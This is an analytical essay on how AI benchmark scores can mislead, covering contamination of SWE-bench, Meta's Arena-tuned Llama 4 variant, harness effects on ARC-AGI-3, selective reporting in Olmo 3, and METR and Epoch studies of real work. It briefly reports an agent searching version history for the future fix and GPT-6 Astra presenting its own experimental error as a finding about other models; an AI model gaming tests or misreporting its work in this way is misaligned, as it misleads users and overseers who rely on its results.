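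OpenAI tested whether other models had seen the tasks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each one. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and corrected code from its identification number alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

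This is convincing evidence that all three companies' models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how many points they gained from this. OpenAI wrote that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. That is a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports, because a model may remember one fix and still have become better at finding others. Agents can also obtain answers without memorising them. Lambert mentions an open model that searched a project's version history for the future fix in 24% of its SWE-bench attempts.

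For less than five months, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI, as a replacement. By the time OpenAI carried out another audit, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Automated screening flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, the same week it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

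A model can pass a task that is classed as broken. The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 tasks, but the agents classed all but 531 tasks as broken, and the engineers all but 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The agents counted about 30 of these (4.1% of the benchmark) and the engineers about 69 (9.4%). Even if the model passed all of them, it also passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', that were supposedly too strict, vague or misleading. It may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements, or the reviewers may have been too severe.

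In its February audit, OpenAI counted faults that lowered scores, and in its July audit it also found faults that raised them. A score from either benchmark could therefore be too low or too high. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks, so other developers cannot recalculate their scores using only the sound tasks.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

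Meta selected one variant of Llama 4 for testing on Chatbot Arena and released a different one. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models based on these votes.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement featured a score of 1417 for the Maverick model, which put it second in the Arena's ranking. The announcement did say that the score belonged to an experimental chat version. The downloadable model was a different version, and it came in around 32nd when the Arena's operators added it to the ranking.

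Arena's operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to please human voters. They changed their rules and published over 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. Meta described it as a version optimised for chat, one of many variants it had experimented with. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test sets, but the Arena case does not depend on whether that rumour is true.

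Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, then reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the release. The researchers identified anonymous entries partly by asking the models who had trained them. Developers could test several variants privately and publish only the score they chose. To show how luck could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received different scores, with other models ranked between them.

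The experimental version of Maverick was better at winning votes. Meta had optimised it for what the Arena measured, and then released a model that behaved differently. By luck alone, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard errors too high on average, which is far too little to explain a fall of 30 places.

Singh and colleagues also argued that developers with more entries collect more of the visitors' questions and votes, which they can use for training. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training mix raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses fixed questions and a language model judge, so the gain with human voters could be smaller.

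The Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's figures and the simulation behind its estimate of how much private testing helps. They said that any developer could submit models, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. They are right that testing variants is useful, since it shows a developer what people prefer before release. That defence works when the developer releases the winning variant, but anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its score was relying on a score that belonged to another model. Singh and colleagues also had a stake in the ranking, as several of them worked at Cohere, which had models in it.

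### Adapting the setup for ARC-AGI-3

A developer can also get a higher score by changing the setup in which the model is tested, even if the test and the model stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (*Results*). Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model needed a special setup to reach this score. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

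A game takes many turns, and the software sends the model a new request at each turn. The two harnesses differ in what they carry over between requests. The standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again.

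The effect was even larger for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September. The foundation tested the model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
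|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

Higher reasoning effort raised the model's score substantially with the standard harness, and it also lowered the cost of the test because the model finished the games in fewer actions. Effort made little difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, which is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort with the standard harness.

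Changing the test setup can badly distort comparisons over time. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score, according to EconoTimes (2026). Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared it with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness. On that harness, the new model improved by 54.9 points, which is still an enormous gain. The other 37.2 points, about 40% of the reported jump, came from the change in setup.

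OpenAI had already objected to the 7.8%. When it ran GPT-5.6 Sol through its own interface, with the reasoning preserved and old context summarised, the model beat Anthropic's Opus 5. The Decoder reports that OpenAI defended this by arguing that a benchmark never measures only the model. ARC Prize replied that it used a standardised approach, with no company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. They also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested the model through an outdated interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

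Both sides have a reasonable case. A customer who builds an agent with OpenAI's software can use the preserved reasoning, so the higher score may be closer to the performance the customer will get. Lambert adds that developers train frontier models in their own harnesses, and that testing them in a different one underestimates their ability. But a harness can also account for much of a score. Lambert reports that in one ARC-AGI-3 environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that people had designed by hand. The Provider Adapter is far more general, since it preserves the model's own work and contains no advice about the games.

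The choice of setup can decide which company's model ranks first, although an engineer comparing two checkpoints could use either setup as long as it stayed the same. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably also with an adapter, but behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

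The adapted setup has also stopped measuring OpenAI's progress. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose from 99.9% to 100% with the adapter and from 62.7% to 70.3% with the standard harness. A laboratory using ARC-AGI-3 to choose between versions of its next model would therefore learn more from the standard harness, even though its models score lower with it.

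## Which capabilities appear to improve

Readers see scores only from the tests a developer kept, so the choice of tests can change how much progress they see. Suppose a new model and its predecessor both take ten tests. Six scores rise by 5 points, two stay the same and two fall by 5, so the average rises by 2 points. If the developer drops the two tests where scores fell because it considers them unreliable, the average gain for the same model becomes 3.75 points. If it keeps only the six where scores rose, the gain is 5 points.

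How misleading the 5 is depends on why the scores changed. If the two models are equally good and the changes are only noise with a standard deviation of σ, about half the scores will still rise, by 0.8σ on average. Retesting both models would make this gain disappear. But if all the changes are real, the six gains will appear again in every retest, and the two losses will stay hidden until somebody runs the dropped tests.

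### Olmo 3 compared with its predecessor

Ettinger and colleagues published enough scores, including many that fell, to try this on real models. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, has models of the same two sizes. When Ai2 enlarged its development suite for Olmo 3, it added mathematics and programming benchmarks that the team tracked during pretraining. If progress follows the suite, scores in these two subjects should have risen the most.

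| Tests | 32 billion parameters: OLMo 2 → Olmo 3 | Change | 7 billion parameters: OLMo 2 → Olmo 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development: mathematics | 53.9 → 61.9 | +8.0 | 41.7 → 54.7 | +13.0 |
| Development: programming | 20.5 → 39.7 | +19.2 | 10.4 → 30.7 | +20.3 |
| Development: science multiple choice | 75.3 → 74.5 | −0.8 | 64.6 → 66.4 | +1.8 |
| Development: other multiple choice | 84.2 → 85.6 | +1.4 | 75.2 → 78.2 | +3.0 |
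| Development: generative question answering | 79.1 → 79.8 | +0.7 | 72.4 → 72.5 | +0.1 |
| Held out: DeepMind Math | 22.0 → 29.6 | +7.6 | 16.2 → 23.7 | +7.5 |
| Held out: LBPP (programming) | 8.2 → 21.8 | +13.6 | 3.1 → 17.1 | +14.0 |
| Held out: MMLU-Pro | 46.9 → 49.7 | +2.8 | 33.1 → 37.3 | +4.2 |
| Held out: BBH (reasoning) | 64.6 → 77.6 | +13.0 | 49.6 → 63.5 | +13.9 |

Among the development tests, scores rose most in mathematics and programming at both model sizes, so luck in a single training run is unlikely to explain the pattern. The two sizes aren't otherwise independent evidence, because Ai2 developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the larger one.

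The individual scores are more uneven than the averages. Ettinger and colleagues list 35 development scores for the larger model. All ten in mathematics and programming rose, and together they account for about 90% of the total gain. Of the other 25 scores, 13 rose and 12 fell, some by so little that the change could be noise. The average gain over all 35 is 5.0 points, but a developer that reported only the 23 rising scores could have announced an average gain of 8.9 points.

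Some group averages also depend on a single test. The group of other multiple-choice tests gained 1.4 points because the lettered version of DROP rose by 18.6. The remaining ten tests fell by an average of 0.4 points.

The average score for generative question answering barely moved, which hid large changes in the smaller model's scores on individual tests. It improved on reading tests that supply a passage containing the answer, gaining 10.0 points on DROP, 4.5 on CoQA and 2.0 on SQuAD. On tests that require it to remember facts, it lost 10.4 points on Jeopardy and 4.8 on Natural Questions. The larger model's scores moved in the same directions, with smaller losses.

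The medical results count against the simplest version of the idea that models improve at what the development suite tests. Medicine was one of the suite's priorities, yet the larger model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 62.2% to 53.8%, and the smaller model's fell by 2 points. Including medicine in the suite did not prevent the decline, although it did allow outsiders to see it. Ceilings cannot explain why the other subjects gained so little, either. OLMo 2 already scored 95% on one of the science tests, but it had plenty of room to improve on MedQA and Natural Questions.

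### What the held-out gains mean

The most favourable reading is that the gains in mathematics and programming reflect real abilities that carry over to new questions. In support of this, both models also improved clearly on DeepMind Math and LBPP, which nobody had used to choose the data.

On a more cautious reading, the held-out tests provide little evidence about anything Ai2 was not already trying to improve, because the team chose each test to match a broad capability that it targeted in pretraining. The larger model gained an average of 9.3 points on these tests, compared with 5.0 on the development tests. The held-out gain was larger because the held-out suite gives more weight to the kinds of task that improved most, so it does not show that the model improved more on unseen material. None of the four held-out tests is devoted to recalling facts, so the suite could not have revealed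 the losses on Jeopardy and Natural Questions.

Both readings seem right. The held-out tests are good evidence that Olmo 3 learned more than the quirks of its development questions, but poor evidence about its abilities as a whole.

Two tests of the same subject can also rank models differently. Olmo 3's smaller model leads Gaperon 8B, another fully open model, by 37.8 points on the development tests in mathematics, but trails it by 10.4 points on DeepMind Math, a held-out test. Gaperon's training data may suit DeepMind Math, or the format of the development tests may lower its scores. Either way, one held-out test is weak evidence of mathematical ability in general.

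The comparison cannot show what caused the changes in performance. Between the two generations, Ai2 doubled the amount of text the model processes at once during pretraining, changed how the model attends to earlier text, and replaced its collection of academic papers. It also changed the pretraining data mix, repeating its code about three times and its mathematical web pages about four and a half times, but using only two thirds of its encyclopedia text. This mix is consistent with a model that programs better and remembers fewer facts, but so are several of the other changes.

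Olmo 3's uneven profile also appears in a comparison with another developer's model, so it is not just a result of some peculiarity of OLMo 2. Stanford's Marin 32B is 12.6 points behind the larger Olmo 3 in mathematics but 7.0 points ahead on MedQA and 5.2 ahead on Jeopardy. To establish that the suite caused the profile, a developer would still have to choose two data mixes from the same pool, one using a suite that includes mathematics and code and the other using a suite that doesn't, and train a full-sized model on each. Ai2's small experiments with single-subject mixes come closer to this than any comparison of finished models.

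### Skills that a program can grade

Mathematics and programming, which both received Ai2's attention, also have answers that a program can grade. Many researchers think AI improves fastest at such tasks for that reason. The best-known form of the argument is Jason Wei's July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, which starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one quickly. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Verifying every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis that took a minute to think of may take years to test.

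NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese commentary on the essay, sets out Wei's "verifier's law". The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify if it meets five conditions:

- There is an objectively right or wrong answer.
- Checking one answer takes seconds.
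- Many answers can be checked at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers, instead of only passing or failing them.

All of these help with reinforcement learning. A check that ranks answers is especially useful early in training, when every attempt fails but some come closer than others. People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing, for example, an answer key for a mathematics problem or automatic tests for a program.

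Developers want the same conditions in a benchmark for comparing training runs. A task that is easy to train on is therefore also likely to stay in the development suite and appear in a release announcement. If Wei is right, published scores will rise fastest on tasks that a program can grade. But the published record would look much the same if models were improving equally at everything, because few developers publish scores for tasks that a program can't grade.

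Some evidence helps separate the effect of verifiability from that of laboratories' attention. Epoch AI analyzed whether AI progress has sped up and found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It noted that laboratories have explicitly targeted these areas and that answers there are easy to check automatically, so other abilities may not have sped up. Progress on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code without external tools, did not accelerate in the same way. A program grades WeirdML too, so verifiability alone apparently isn't enough to produce acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setup. But it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the first reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

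Developers' models also have different strengths among tasks that are equally easy to grade. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On the software engineering version it scored 164, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Different priorities could explain why each company is ahead in a different subject, as could different data or luck in model design, but verifiability cannot.

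OpenAI's own figures don't fit a simple version of the law either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, meaning the software that runs a trained model. Code is presumably the easier of the two to grade. But the law is about how easily an AI can learn a task, and a task can be easy to grade and still very hard to do. A proper test of the law would follow tasks of similar initial difficulty and compare how fast models improve on them.

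### Automatic tests and human reviewers

Even in programming, an automatic grader checks only part of what makes the work useful. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, graded code from early-2025 agents in two ways. The agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR ran each task's automatic tests on their code. A reviewer also judged one randomly chosen attempt per task on whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. Reviewers looked for missing or incorrect functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other code quality problems.

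METR later summarized that the code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed the review. Eighteen tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 12 points. But both grades apply to the same code, so differences between easy and hard tasks cannot explain the gap. Sutskever blamed training tasks that imitate evaluations for gaps between scores and usefulness. METR's result is compatible with this explanation, but a simpler one is that the automatic tests never checked the documentation, so a model could pass them without writing any.

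METR followed this up on SWE-bench in March 2026 and found that project maintainers would reject many of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) lists coding style, the projects' own standards and complex project logic among the remaining weaknesses. METR (2026) cautioned that the models had one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually get feedback and revise their work, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. It also stressed that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models, but said their scores are hard to translate into real-world ability.

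These studies show that automatic scores overstate how much usable work a model can do. The scores would also overstate how fast models improve if reviewers accepted a smaller share of passing solutions from newer models than from older ones. Suppose an older model passes the tests on 40% of tasks and a newer one on 80%, and reviewers accept half of the older model's passing solutions. If they also accept half of the newer model's, the share of tasks with usable solutions doubles from 20% to 40%, like the test score. If they accept only 30% of the newer model's, it rises from 20% to 24%. Training heavily against automatic tests might produce the second result. Finding out would require repeating the human review on several generations of models, with the same tasks and standards.

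### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

METR has since added tasks that call for more judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. The improvement on hard-to-score tasks is evidence against the strongest form of the verifiability argument, which predicts no progress without an automatic grader.

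Models are still much weaker at some of these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

A model can improve at a task and still be bad at it, so these findings do not contradict each other. The way people score judgement tasks also makes improvement harder to see. If METR counted only useful evaluations, a model whose designs went from hopeless to nearly usable would score zero both times. Small models likewise score zero on programming problems even as the probabilities they assign to correct programs rise. People also have to read every answer, which limits the number of tasks and makes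 the scores noisier. Slow measured progress on judgement tasks could therefore mean that models are improving slowly, or that the measurements are too coarse to detect faster progress.

Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by giving partial credit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements first. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task.

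The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, like coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, for example, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed the mistake.

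In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, again on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index. The index compares models with each other, so a model can lead it while falling short of what an employer needs. The result comes from one small research organisation that graded its own work, and jobs elsewhere may be easier or harder to automate. The test's great advantage is that its tasks come from ordinary work, and nobody selected them for giving a steady signal during training.

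Epoch's assessment also includes a case of selection in the opposite direction from the toy example. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Suppose a model scores 100% on one task and 65% on each of five others. Its average is about 71%, but removing the solved task lowers it to 65%. Removing solved tasks over several years could keep the average score roughly constant while AI took over more of the work. Benchmark developers do something similar when they replace saturated tests with harder ones, so selection does not always exaggerate progress.

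### Proofs of open problems

Some of the strongest evidence of progress in 2026 came from problems that had no answer key. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n^2.25. Mowshowitz adds that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

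Nobody had solved these problems, so no development suite can have contained their solutions. This rules out both contamination and familiarity with the expected answer as explanations. Many researchers had expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. Repeated attempts don't inflate the result as they inflate the best of many benchmark scores, because a thousand failed proofs don't make the next one any more likely to get an invalid step past a proof checker.

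The proofs show that the gains in mathematics extend far beyond the competition problems in a typical suite. They provide much less evidence about subjects in which nobody can check an answer so reliably. A proof written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, meets four of Wei's five conditions almost perfectly. It falls short only on the last, because the final check accepts or rejects a proof without ranking failed attempts. Developers have also prioritized mathematics for years. A comparable result in a neglected subject with no automatic grader would be better evidence that progress is general.

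Developers announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they tried without success, so there is a selection effect here too. The proofs show what the best systems can do at their best, but estimating how often a model would solve a typical open problem also requires the number of failures.

### Measuring the size and direction of progress

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure progress in an interpretable unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that many of the original tasks were very unrealistic and that METR scored all of them automatically. It also points out that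 horizons are much shorter if a model has to succeed 80% of the time, although they grow at a similar rate.

The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would multiply every model's horizon by the same amount, so it would not affect the doubling time. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress.

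ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time. More skilled people would finish faster, so the hardest tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical professional.

A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that models improve by the same amount with each doubling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's chart gives both jumps the same distance because both are tenfold increases, so on this analysis it overstates the earlier jump relative to the later one.

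Even a careful measure can give a stable trend without establishing how large the progress is. Ordinary benchmark averages are less informative about size, since they also depend on which tests the developer keeps and how it weights them. They can support a claim such as "this model scores 8 points higher on these mathematics problems than its predecessor", but not a claim about how much more capable the model is overall, because the 5.0 and the 8.9 in the Olmo comparison describe the same two models.

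Scores can reveal more about which capabilities improved or declined if a developer publishes all of them, including those that fell. Olmo 3's individual results show that the models got much better at programming and worse at recalling facts, at both sizes. The averages for each subject hide part of that, and a single overall score would hide all of it. The results don't cover tests that were dropped from the suite, so nobody can tell from them whether Olmo 3 is better or worse than OLMo 2 at the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, for example. Ai2 has released both models, so anyone can still run the missing tests. With a closed model, only the developer can compare all the versions it trained, and outsiders can't test even the released ones after the company withdraws them.
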